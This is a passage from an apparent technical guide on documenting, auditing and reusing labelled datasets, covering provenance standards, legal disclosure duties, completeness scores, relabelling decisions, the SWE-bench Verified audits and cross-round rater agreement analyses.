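Filling in the entries is tedious, and Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 dataset track reported difficulties with submission, mainly because of hosting limits and Croissant files. A language model can draft the entries, and people who checked one model's answers judged 83.4% of them fully correct. Most of the faults were incomplete answers or misplaced facts, and under a tenth were made-up information. The checkers agreed much less about `dataAnnotationAnalysis`, the property for annotator agreement scores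 (Gwet's AC1 of 0.45), than about whether the dataset receives regular updates (0.96). Since they often disagreed on whether a summary of the label analysis was right, a table of numbers is the safer way to publish a scorecard.

### Standards for companies

Companies that buy or share data worry instead about whether they may use it at all. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 to address this. The standards group their fields under source, provenance and use. Some record who issued the dataset, where and when the data originated, and how it was produced. Others cover confidentiality, proof of consent, the licence, the intended use and the countries where a company may store or process the data. In 2025 OASIS, a body that develops open technical standards, set up a committee to turn the Alliance's standards into a formal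 standard.

Croissant better covers what a researcher needs to load and examine the data, down to single columns and labels. The Alliance's fields suit a purchasing or legal department that must approve a dataset before anyone opens it. They would have revealed the licence problem in Dogwood if the creators of its parent datasets had filled them in. None of the fields is dedicated to task versions, labels per item or agreement scores.

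The two approaches can be combined. Croissant 1.1 can express conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only", in a form that software can check, using terms from medical research and from another W3C standard. A company could therefore keep the legal facts and the labelling history in one file.

### Legal duties

Three sets of rules require some developers to document their data. Their demands differ, and none of them prescribes a scorecard:

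| Rule | Who must comply | Labelling details | Measurements of label quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Labelling procedures, where relevant | A general duty of data quality, but no named measurement |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | None in the public summary | None |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Types of labels only | None |

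Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the practice described here. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This covers matters including the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions about what it measures, possible biases, and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" for their purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.

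Annex IV sets out the technical documentation for such a system. It mentions datasheets by name and requires the documentation to cover the data's provenance, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, so it may never reach the next team that wants to use the data.

These articles do not mention Krippendorff's alpha, a minimum number of raters or a second round, but a provider would still struggle to show that its labels are as free of errors as possible without measuring them. If a company trained a hiring tool for Portugal on American raters' assessments of CVs, a small round with Portuguese raters and a normalised xRR would give direct evidence of whether those assessments suit the setting. If the assessments came from a public dataset with no record of the raters, the company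 would have to gather that evidence itself, because the duty falls on the provider regardless of who did the labelling.

The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should confirm the date for their system in the current consolidated text.

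Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders find out whether that content may have included their work. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's template covers public datasets, licensed data, material gathered from websites, user data and synthetic data. A summary could name a public dataset without giving any information about who labelled it.

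California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must post a general description of their training data on their website, including its sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and any cleaning or other processing. They must also give the period in which they collected the data and the dates they first used it, which many voluntary formats don't distinguish.

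For labelled datasets, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the types of labels. A developer could comply by listing "hateful, offensive or normal" without describing the raters or their instructions, or disclosing that the raters agreed on little.

### ISO/IEC 5259

ISO/IEC 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning, is based on measurement and has been published in parts since 2024. Part 1 defines terms, Part 2 defines measures of data quality, Part 3 covers management, Part 4 describes the working process, including how an organisation labels training data, and Part 5 covers oversight by the organisation's leaders.

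ISO/IEC 5259 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It suits a company that wants an orderly way to set and check quality targets, but the company still has to make the choices described in the sections on measurement. A certificate or a reference to the standard in a dataset's documentation is therefore a reason to ask for the measurements behind it.

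## Judging an existing record before reuse

A team that finds a promising dataset seldom gets a full provenance record with a scorecard inside it. It usually gets a paper, a download page and a file of final labels, and has to decide from these whether to build on the data. The work has five steps:

1. Score what the documentation contains.
2. List the missing facts that matter for the new use.
3. Try to recover them.
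4. Relabel a random sample of the items.
5. Accept the dataset, relabel it, restrict its use or reject it.

The first three steps mostly require reading. They come first because a licence that forbids the planned use can rule out reuse before anyone pays a rater.

### How completeness scores work

A completeness score starts from a list of facts that good documentation should contain. Somebody marks each fact as present or absent and averages the marks. Three recent schemes differ in how they mark the facts and in who marks them.

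*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) contains 143 questions that begin "Does the document mention" or something similar. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". A paper that only says consent was voluntary gets a "yes", while one that also prints the message participants received gets a "yes with evidence or justification", which is useful because readers can judge the message themselves. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even a "yes" describes only the documentation and does not confirm that the dataset meets the standard.

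*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) uses a shorter list of 39 facts, the Documentation Test Sheet. Each fact scores 1 if the reader can find it and 0 if not. A dataset's score is the average over the facts that apply, so a dataset with 15 facts present, 21 missing and 3 inapplicable scores 15 ÷ 36, or 0.42. The study first appeared at a conference in 2023, so it describes download pages as they were before then.

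Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, mark answers in five areas of a framework called the System Card as 1 (full), 0 (partial) or −1 (missing). The average for each area is red below 0.39, green above 0.79 and yellow in between. An area with six full answers, two partial and two missing scores (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.40, which is barely yellow even though eight of the ten questions have some answer.

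| | TEDI | Documentation Test Sheet | System Card scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Outside readers | Outside readers | The dataset's owners |
| What they consult | Papers, datasheets and websites | Only the page where people download the data | Their own knowledge |
| Applied to | 114 datasets containing human voices | 100 popular datasets on four websites | 4 datasets about people |
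| Best-covered area | Usefulness for a task | Uses | Motivation (1.00 for all four) |
| Weak areas | Consent, privacy, maintenance | Collection and processing | Collection (red for all four) |

Hutiri and colleagues expected thin documentation, so instead of reporting all 143 answers for each dataset, they grouped the questions into categories. They counted a category as covered if a single answer was "yes", so one "yes" to any of the nine questions on consent was enough. The results are poor even in what they call the most optimistic view. Licensing was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets covered, and naming a licence was enough to cover it. Very few datasets came with a procedure for removing records, numbering versions or retiring the data.

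Very few of the 100 datasets scored above 0.5 on the Documentation Test Sheet. The highest score went to a collection of over 300,000 news articles on Hugging Face.

The System Card scorecard also has problems. A dataset gets −1 if its owner reports that some records are incomplete, but 0 if the owner doesn't know. An owner who has never checked for errors can report "no known errors" and earn 1. A hospital dataset published in raw form received −1.00 for preprocessing, although the paper's discussion describes it as ineligible for evaluation in that area. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs from the web, received 0.17 for documenting its collection in the results table but −1.00 in the text.

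The schemes are most useful as checklists. A total score doesn't show which facts are missing, and scores from different schemes aren't comparable.

### The entries most often missing

Ramírez and colleagues checked 171 papers on crowdsourcing experiments for 38 details. The average paper reported 49.9% of the details that applied to its experiment. Limited space was only a small part of the reason, since even long papers had a median of only 51.5%, compared with 42.4% for short ones. Papers from 2017 to 2020 were not clearly more complete than those from 2013 to 2016, although they covered ethics somewhat better.

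The table combines that audit with Rondina and colleagues' results. The percentages cover only the cases to which a fact applied.

| Missing or present fact | Download pages that gave it | Experiment papers that gave it explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items or participants | 90% | 90.1% |
| Instructions, or how labelling and cleaning worked | 39% | 61.4% |
| Labels per item | Not checked | 44.6% |
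| How the creators combined the labels | Not checked | 35.2% |
| Raters' demographics | Not checked | 34.7% |
| Whether raters could return | Not checked | 27.1% |
| Dates of collection, or of the experiment | 19% | 14.6% |
| The resulting labels, raw or combined | Not checked | 8.8% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% | Not checked |
| Source code of the interface | Not checked | 4.1% |
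| A list of corrections (erratum), or what happened to old versions | 0% | Not checked |

The right-hand column covers experiments, not datasets, so it is only a guide to what a dataset paper will leave out. In both columns, authors give the size of the work but leave out what somebody would need to repeat it. Dates are among the facts least often reported in both, though recording them at the time takes almost no effort.

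Datasets with crowdsourced labels may need extra care. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) analysed the documentation of 6,481 datasets on Hugging Face and found that crowdsourced datasets tended to have less complete documentation (a correlation of −0.384). They suggest this is because such projects are hard to coordinate, but a correlation can't confirm that.

Information may also be missing from a download page because the website's form has no obvious place for it. Rondina and colleagues found a licence on every OpenML and UCI page but on only 48% of Hugging Face pages. Collection dates appeared on 48% of Kaggle pages and 4% of Hugging Face pages. The creators may have known the dates, so a reader should look elsewhere before concluding that they are lost.

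### Deciding which gaps matter

A gap matters if one plausible answer would change the decision. A team in Lagos that wants to train a moderation system on American posts might sort the gaps like this:

| Missing fact | Why it matters in Lagos | What to do if nobody can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The creators may have forbidden commercial use | Ask for permission, or reject the dataset |
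| Raters' country | Americans may misread local expressions | Relabel a sample with Nigerian raters |
| Instructions | "Abusive" may have excluded insults to ethnic groups | Relabel such posts separately |
| Labels per item | A doubtful label looks the same as a unanimous one | Treat every label as if one rater had given it |
| Raters' pay | It affects care, and the team may have ethical rules on pay | Rely on the relabelled sample for quality; settle the ethical question separately |

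Another team that wanted only the text, to train a spelling corrector, could ignore most of these gaps, but not the licence. Relabelling the posts can make up for an unknown rater pool, but it can't provide consent or a right to use them.

### Recovering a missing history

The search should start with the data. Labelling cannot have ended before the date of the newest post, and a column of rater codes shows how many people worked on each item. The search should then move to the code repository, every version of the paper with its appendices, and finally the authors.

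When a record is missing a date, other dates can narrow it down. Suppose the newest post in a dataset is from 9 March 2021 and the label file entered the repository on 14 May. If the team collected all the posts before labelling any, the labelling took place between those dates. A repository's history is better evidence than the date on a downloaded file, because copying or unpacking the file can change its date. However, the history shows when somebody uploaded the labels, which may be months after the raters finished.

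Papers describing the same dataset should be compared, since they can disagree even on the annotation platform or the annotators' pay. The original paper is usually more trustworthy than a later summary, but when the dataset's creators contradict themselves, only their files or invoices can settle the matter.

Supplementary files are of limited help because few papers include them. In the audit by Ramírez and colleagues, only 15 of 171 papers did. Links can also break. Two papers linked to input data that was no longer available, and two linked to missing interface code.

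Authors can fill some gaps from memory, but they may have moved on to other work, and memory is poor evidence for details such as the wording of a pilot. A specific question such as "Could people outside the United States take the task?" is easier to answer than a general one such as "Who were the raters?" Authors who used Mechanical Turk can look up dates and payments there until 28 January 2027.

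Searching cannot recover a fact that nobody collected. If the platform never told the creators where raters lived, the accurate entry is "unknown; authors asked on 4 December 2026". The record should also give the source of every recovered fact, so that later readers can tell the creators' statements from inferences.

### Documentation written by software

Language models can do some of this reading. Zhang and colleagues built a system that searches a dataset's paper and web page repeatedly, refining its query until it has an answer for each field or stops making progress. They compared the results with data cards that human annotators had prepared and scored both from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness.

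| Judges | Average for generated data cards | Average for annotators' data cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.48 | 4.31 |
| First group of people | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Second group of people | 2.74 | 3.70 |

The system's data cards outscored those written by human annotators only when language models did the scoring, although the paper's summary states that the system surpasses human-authored cards. Both groups of human raters, all master's students in data science, preferred the annotators' cards, the second group by almost a full point. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups differed a good deal in how harshly they marked.

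A second part of the system is riskier for provenance because it can fill fields left empty after the search with text based on the cards of similar datasets. Zhang and colleagues forbid this for facts unique to one dataset, such as its developers, but allow it for fields such as limitations and intended use. A borrowed limitation may be a sensible guess, but it is not evidence about the dataset, and it makes a missing entry look complete. Raters' country, dates and agreement should never come from another dataset's card.

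Someone judging a dataset is safer having the model quote the passage that supports each entry and leave the field empty if there is none. A person can then check the quotations much faster than they could read every source.

### A full record with bad labels

Elm, an invented dataset, illustrates the limits of even complete documentation. It contains 8,000 posts from a Brazilian forum, each labelled "abusive" or "acceptable" by five raters. Its creators published the source, licence, consent, platform, pay, dates, instructions, screenshots, raw labels and an alpha of 0.84. Elm would score 1.00 on the Documentation Test Sheet and get the higher mark on each of TEDI's 12 questions about annotation.

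One listed processing step reads "Translated into English by machine before labelling." The raters were Americans who could not read Portuguese. The translation program had softened many insults into polite complaints and turned some friendly teasing between football supporters into threats. The raters agreed because they all read the same faulty English. The published files pair the raters' labels with the original Portuguese.

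Nothing in Elm's record is false. Disclosing the translation even raises the completeness score, because it counts as one more documented step. Someone reading the record with a Brazilian moderation system in mind could quickly spot the problem, but not by counting the entries.

There is little evidence on whether real readers spot such things. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied how readily engineers notice, analyse and act on ethical issues while preparing training data. The title of Boyd's 2021 paper states its conclusion that datasheets help engineers notice and understand such issues. That is encouraging, but noticing an ethical problem is different from predicting whether labels will remain reliable in a new setting. Rondina and colleagues did not test their sheet with users, and Hutiri and colleagues leave how auditors would use TEDI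 to future work. A direct test would give engineers several datasets of known quality, provide full records to only some of the engineers, and count how often each group chose the right dataset.

### Deciding with 200 relabelled posts

Suppose a team wants to use Elm to moderate a Brazilian forum. The team draws 200 posts at random and has two panels of three Brazilian raters label them in Portuguese, without seeing the old labels. Each panel's majority vote counts as its label. At £0.90 per 20 labels, the 1,200 labels cost £54 before fees.

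Before looking at the results, the team decides to accept the labels if the whole 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is below 15%, and to reject them if the whole interval is above 30%. For any other result, the team examines the labels more closely.

The first panel disagrees with the old labels on 34 of the 200 posts, or 17%. The usual approximation for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 200) = 0.052

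The interval therefore runs from about 12% to 22%. The same 17% would have given an interval of about 7% to 27% with only 50 posts, and about 14% to 20% with 800. If the disagreement is close to zero, the approximation fails and the team should use a method such as the Wilson interval.

The two new panels also disagree with each other on 14 posts, or 7%, so not all of the 17% is error in the old labels. A limit of 5% would therefore have been unreasonable, because even a faithful repetition would probably have failed it.

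The overall figure also hides a worse one:

| Old label | Posts in the sample | Posts the first panel labelled differently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Acceptable | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Total | 200 | 34 | 17% |

The first panel found 46 abusive posts. Elm's old labels marked only 26 of them (57%) as abusive. A model trained on those labels would learn to ignore much of the abuse it is supposed to find.

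The team sorts the 34 posts by topic. Only 4 come from the forum's technical-help boards, which supplied 90 of the 200 posts. The other 30 come from the 110 posts on football and politics, a disagreement rate of 27%. The help boards use plain language that translates well.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it means for Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The whole interval is below the limit, and no important label does much worse | Ruled out: the disagreement could be 22%, and the old labels miss too much abuse |
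| Relabel | The posts are suitable and the fault is in the labelling | About £1,080 for three new labels on every post, or £594 for the 4,400 or so on football and politics |
| Restrict | The labels hold up for part of the data or for a less demanding use | Keep the old labels only for the help boards |
| Reject | The disagreement is too high to justify repairs, or the problem is one that new labels can't fix | Not justified, since the posts, licence and consent are sound |

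The sensible decision is to relabel the football and politics posts and keep the help-board labels provisionally. They are provisional because the team noticed the difference between topics after seeing the results, and if it had compared enough topics, one would have looked good by luck. Collecting three labels each for another 200 help-board posts would cost £27 and test the pattern on fresh data.

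Restricting Elm to the help boards would be cheaper, but users there seldom abuse one another. The team would have reliable labels but hardly any examples of the abuse it wants to detect.

A different use could lead to a different decision. A researcher studying how machine translation changes the tone of Portuguese might accept every label unchanged, because she needs the American raters' mistakes for her study.

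### Quality findings expire

Even a careful check can become outdated, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI models. Each problem is a real bug report or request from a public software project. Hidden tests determine whether a model's solution is right, so they serve the same purpose as labels in other datasets.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two faults: a description too vague to be fair, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a problem if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI published the instructions and all the ratings, which is more than most dataset creators publish.

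OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

| Result of the 2026 audit | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
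| Tests checked for features missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. The true share may be higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

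These faults were present in 2024, and three reviewers per problem missed them. The reviewers need not have been very careless. About 1,160 of the 1,699 problems failed the first review and 539 passed. If 16.4% of those that passed were faulty, 88 faulty problems got through. Even if every excluded problem was faulty, so that the reviewers caught 93% of the faulty problems, they still missed these 88. Some exclusions were probably mistaken, which would make the real detection rate lower, but any check of a pool with this many faults will miss a noticeable number.

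The faults mattered more by 2026. In August 2024, OpenAI's best result with GPT-4o was 33.2%, and most of the failures were real errors by the model. By February 2026 the best models had reached 80.9%, failing about 96 problems. With at least 82 faulty problems in the set, bad tests could account for most of the remaining failures. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%.

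The second cause of decline did arise over time. The problems and their solutions are public, so they end up in models' training data, and rising scores partly reflected what models had already read. OpenAI warned of this in 2024. In 2026 it tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce some original solutions or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the description lacked.

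OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that set's 731 public problems, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. Software agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 problems as closely, so this audit too could have missed some broken ones.

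When someone reuses a dataset, the date of its last quality check is as important as the result. The check needs repeating when models score close to the maximum the data allows, when new models may have trained on the answers, or when the planned use requires more precision than the original use.

Epoch AI's page is a good example of how to keep such a record current. It now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" and lists each change to the test with a date, a version number and the expected effect on scores. It also explains that Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for one of its models, so results published under the same name came from slightly different sets of problems.

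## Tracing a quality problem to its cause

When a model trained on reused data fails, or a second round of labelling doesn't match the first, there are usually several possible causes. A team can narrow them down in four steps:

1. Locate the problem by breaking the results down by label, item, rater, group of raters and round.
2. Compare the pattern on the scorecard with patterns that have known causes.
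3. List the recorded conditions that differ, either between rounds or between the original labelling and the new use.
4. Change one of those conditions and relabel a sample, alongside a baseline round in which nothing changes.

### Locating the problem

Suppose a moderation model trained on the 12,000 forum posts misses a lot of abuse. The team draws 200 posts at random from each quarter of the dataset and has a new panel mark them as abusive or acceptable. It then counts how often the panel's majority vote differs from the final label.

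| Posts | Labels that differ (of 200) | Change just before this batch, according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | 16 (8%) | None: first version of the task |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 18 (9%) | Clearer wording |
| 6,001 to 9,000 | 17 (8.5%) | "Abusive" split into "threat" and "insult" |
| 9,001 to 12,000 | 42 (21%) | New raters |

An overall rate of 12% would not have shown this. The breakdown makes the new wording and the split unlikely causes, and suggests the problem began on 6 April, when the project replaced its raters.

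But the log entry for that day covers at least three changes. Raters in Kenya replaced raters in South Africa, a vendor replaced Prolific, and employees replaced freelancers. The last 3,000 posts may also be harder to judge than the rest. To separate these explanations, the team asks two new groups on Prolific, one South African and one Kenyan, to label 400 posts from the last batch. If only the Kenyan group matches the vendor's staff, region is the likely cause. If the two new groups match each other but not the staff, the team should look at how the vendor trained, paid or hurried its employees. If no two groups match, the posts are probably hard to judge.

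### From pattern to test

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is low in every round, but normalised xRR is close to 1 | People differ on the question, or every round used the same vague instructions | Give half of a new group a clearer definition and see whether agreement rises |
| One label is weak in every round, although raters use it often | Its meaning overlaps with another label's | Merge the two labels in the raw data and recalculate, then relabel with new definitions |
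| One label is weak and raters hardly use it | Too few examples | Add items that probably deserve the label, with the same instructions |
| Agreement falls for nearly every label in one round | The people in that round, or a change nobody recorded | Recalculate without suspect raters, then run the round again |
| Agreement is good in each round, but normalised xRR is low | A condition that differs between the rounds | List the differences, then change one at a time |
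| The rounds correlate well, but a few items move a long way | Those items mean something different to the new raters | Relabel them with raters of different ages or from different places |
| Items keep their order, but the average score shifts | A different threshold, perhaps from new wording or a new layout | Run the old and new versions of the task side by side |
| The labels repeat well, but the model still fails | The choice of items, duplicates, or a mismatch with the place of use | Check the lineage and label a sample from the place of use |

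These are starting points, and one dataset can fit several rows. The first row is the hardest to interpret because repeating a task reveals only what differs between rounds. If every round uses the same confusing definition, the fault recurs each time and the results look stable.

### The nine repeated datasets

Inel and colleagues applied their scorecard to nine datasets, five of them based on the same ten news videos.

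| Dataset | Agreement in each round | Comparison between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Video concepts of any kind | 0.43, 0.40, 0.44 | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Events in the videos | 0.44, 0.37, 0.41 | Rank correlation 0.89 to 0.90 |
| People in the videos | 0.41, 0.40, 0.39 | Rank correlation 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Locations in the videos | 0.30, 0.38, 0.34 | Rank correlation 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Organizations in the videos | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 | Rank correlation 0.85 to 0.87 |
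| Product reviews | 0.41, 0.33, 0.32, 0.20, 0.36 | xRR about as low as agreement |
| Crisis tweets | 0.59, 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.65 | xRR about as high as agreement |
| Facial expressions | 0.25, 0.23, 0.50, 0.13 | Rank correlation −0.09 to 0.72, depending on the emotion and the pools |
| Word similarity | 0.59, 0.57, 0.50 | Rank correlation 0.84 to 0.95 |

#### Video concepts

Workers on Mechanical Turk watched a news broadcast of one or two minutes, then ticked every relevant concept in a machine-generated list of about 11. Agreement among workers was low, but agreement between rounds (cross-replication reliability, or xRR) was close to agreement within each round, and the share of workers who ticked each concept hardly changed from round to round. Inel and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from the task itself, because relevance is subjective.

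That may be right, but the three rounds can't establish it. They used the same instructions, platform and entry conditions, and workers could return for later rounds. The results would look the same if "relevant" was too vague, and some workers ticked whatever appeared on screen while others ticked only the main subject.

The spread of the labels also suggests that the disagreement is uneven. For concepts of any kind, the standard deviation averaged about 0.3, where 0 is unanimous and 0.5 is an even split, and it varied by about 0.2 from concept to concept. With 15 workers per concept, both figures can hold only if roughly three in ten concepts had no dissenters. A sensible next step is therefore to read the concepts that split the workers. If most of them are, say, things shown only briefly, adding a sentence to the instructions might resolve the disagreement.

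#### Product reviews

In each of five rounds, at least 68 workers read 20 reviews of fashion items and decided whether each described a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Agreement was low in every round, and always lowest for "fit". Inel and colleagues suspect that the reviews are ambiguous or the options overlap, and they recommend redesigning the task. A customer who finds a jacket tight across the shoulders, for example, could be describing a problem with either size or fit.

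The published figures are enough for a partial test without new labelling. The agreement score for "neither" is calculated with "size" and "fit" combined, so it is also the score the task would have had if those two were a single option.

| Round | Agreement with three options | Agreement with "size" and "fit" merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

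Merging the options helps slightly in every round. Workers also disagreed about whether a review described a problem at all, so clarifying only the difference between size and fit would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

The fourth round has a separate problem, since its agreement was low even with the options merged. Its workers were also less accurate than those in the other rounds, but not significantly. The only recorded differences between the rounds are the week and the workers. All the workers saw the 20 reviews in the same order, so comparing the five rounds could not show whether that order had an effect.

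#### Crisis tweets

Agreement varied widely across the nine options for the crisis tweets. It was 0.82 to 0.95 for injured or dead people, 0.22 to 0.29 for "other useful information", and close to zero for missing, trapped or found people. Inel and colleagues suggest that agreement on the last two may be low because workers rarely chose them.

The two cases probably need different tests. The score for missing people would be near zero in all five rounds if none of the 20 tweets concerned them and workers occasionally chose the option by mistake. Adding a few tweets that are clearly about missing people would show whether the option works. For "other useful information", workers agreed slightly but steadily, so they had some shared idea of what belonged there, which a written definition might strengthen.

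Agreement was lower in the first round than in any later one for eight of the nine options, so the wording of a single option is unlikely to be the cause. Inel and colleagues point out that the workers' overall accuracy was also lower in the first round. Again, the only possible explanations in the record are the week and the people.

### Facial expressions in four rater pools

The facial-expression data come from the experiment by Wong and colleagues in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Inel and colleagues analysed just over a thousand of its video clips and added a fourth pool of "internationals". Agreement ranged from 0.13 in the international pool to 0.50 in one of the cities.

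The record is the first place to look for the cause, but in this case it contradicts itself. The overview table in Inel and colleagues' paper lists the rater pool as the "same" in all rounds, while the text names four different pools. A reader who relied on the table would rule out a change in rater pool, which is the most likely cause. The paper also describes the agreement scores as Krippendorff's alpha in one place and as a version of Cohen's kappa in another.

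The cities are probably in the wrong order too. According to the text, the third round, with the score of 0.50, took place in Budapest. But in Wong and colleagues' full data, Kuala Lumpur had the highest agreement on all 31 labels. The figures for contentment make the mix-up fairly clear:

| | Agreement on contentment | Relation to the other two pools |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest (full data) | 0.23 | Matches Mexico City to some extent |
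| Mexico City (full data) | 0.45 | Matches Budapest to some extent |
| Kuala Lumpur (full data) | 0.64 | Matches neither |
| Round 1 (2023 analysis) | 0.23 | Matches round 2 to some extent |
| Round 2 (2023 analysis) | 0.50 | Matches round 1 to some extent |
| Round 3 (2023 analysis) | 0.71 | Matches neither |

The third round was therefore almost certainly Kuala Lumpur. A team that trusted the text would look for an explanation in the wrong city.

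Inel and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the international pool to its diversity. They write that this pool had the lowest agreement for almost all emotions, but in their table that is true of only 19 of the 30. Diversity should have some effect, because differences between countries can add to the disagreement between raters within a single round.

A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In an equal mixture of raters from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, two raters chosen at random would come from the same city a third of the time. For sadness, average agreement was 0.56 within the cities and 0.49 between them, so agreement in the mixture should be about 0.51. In the international pool it was 0.22. Either the pool's members differed from one another far more than raters from the three cities do, or something else was wrong, such as careless work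 or looser entry conditions. Inel and colleagues don't report the pool's countries, pay or entry conditions.

One test would be to recruit another international pool but have two people from the same country judge each clip. If agreement rose to the level seen in the cities, diversity would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, the team should look at how the platform recruited and paid these raters.

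The data don't allow a closer search. Each clip had at most two raters per pool, so its labels can show whether they disagreed but not whether one rater departed from a majority. This is why the scorecard's entries for variability and number of raters are blank. The raters appear in the public file as "Rater 1" and "Rater 2" for every clip, and these placeholders don't identify particular people, so the file can't be used to find out whether one careless person labelled thousands of clips.

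Even the comparison between cities doesn't isolate the effect of region, because average pay also differed. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences in agreement on "contemplation" strictly to the rater pools, on the grounds that the clips, platform and task were the same.

### Word similarity over two decades

WordSim-353, with its original round and two reruns on Mechanical Turk, is the best case for working through all four steps. Agreement was similar in all three, so the single-round entries give little sign of a problem. The comparison between rounds does:

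| Rounds | Agreement in each | xRR | Normalised xRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and first rerun | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Original and second rerun | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| First and second rerun | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.49 ÷ √(0.59 × 0.57) = 0.84. Inel and colleagues label the second xRR, 0.44, with the same pair of rounds as the first, but it can only compare the original with the second rerun.

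*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) gives slightly different agreement scores for the same rounds (0.59, 0.59 and 0.52), which change the normalised values to 0.83, 0.79 and 0.96. With either paper's scores, the two reruns match almost perfectly and the original round differs from both.

#### Which pairs changed

The next step is to look at individual pairs. The largest change in average score was for "Arafat" and "peace", which fell from 6.73 out of 10 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004. For "Maradona" and "football", Inel and colleagues describe a fall to very low similarity, but the figure Welty and colleagues report is the standard deviation, which rose from 1.13 to 3.56. The new raters were deeply divided, perhaps because some remembered the footballer and others had never heard of him.

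Many of the pairs that changed most contain names, while only one of the 50 pairs that changed least does ("Harvard" and "Yale"). Pairs of ordinary words often kept almost the same score. For example, "situation" and "conclusion" went from 4.81 to 4.80.

The ordinary pairs were also affected. The average standard deviation over all pairs rose from 1.7 to 2.06, and the pairs that the first raters disagreed on were often not the ones that the new raters disagreed on (a correlation of 0.26). The dataset may therefore have two problems with different causes, one limited to names and one more general.

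#### What the change does to a model's score

Researchers use WordSim-353 to test programs that estimate how similar two words are. The usual score is the rank correlation between a program's estimates and the human averages. Welty and colleagues took the stored estimates of four programs and scored them against all three rounds:

| Labels used for scoring | ESA | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR+TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
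| Original round | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| First rerun | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Second rerun | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 |

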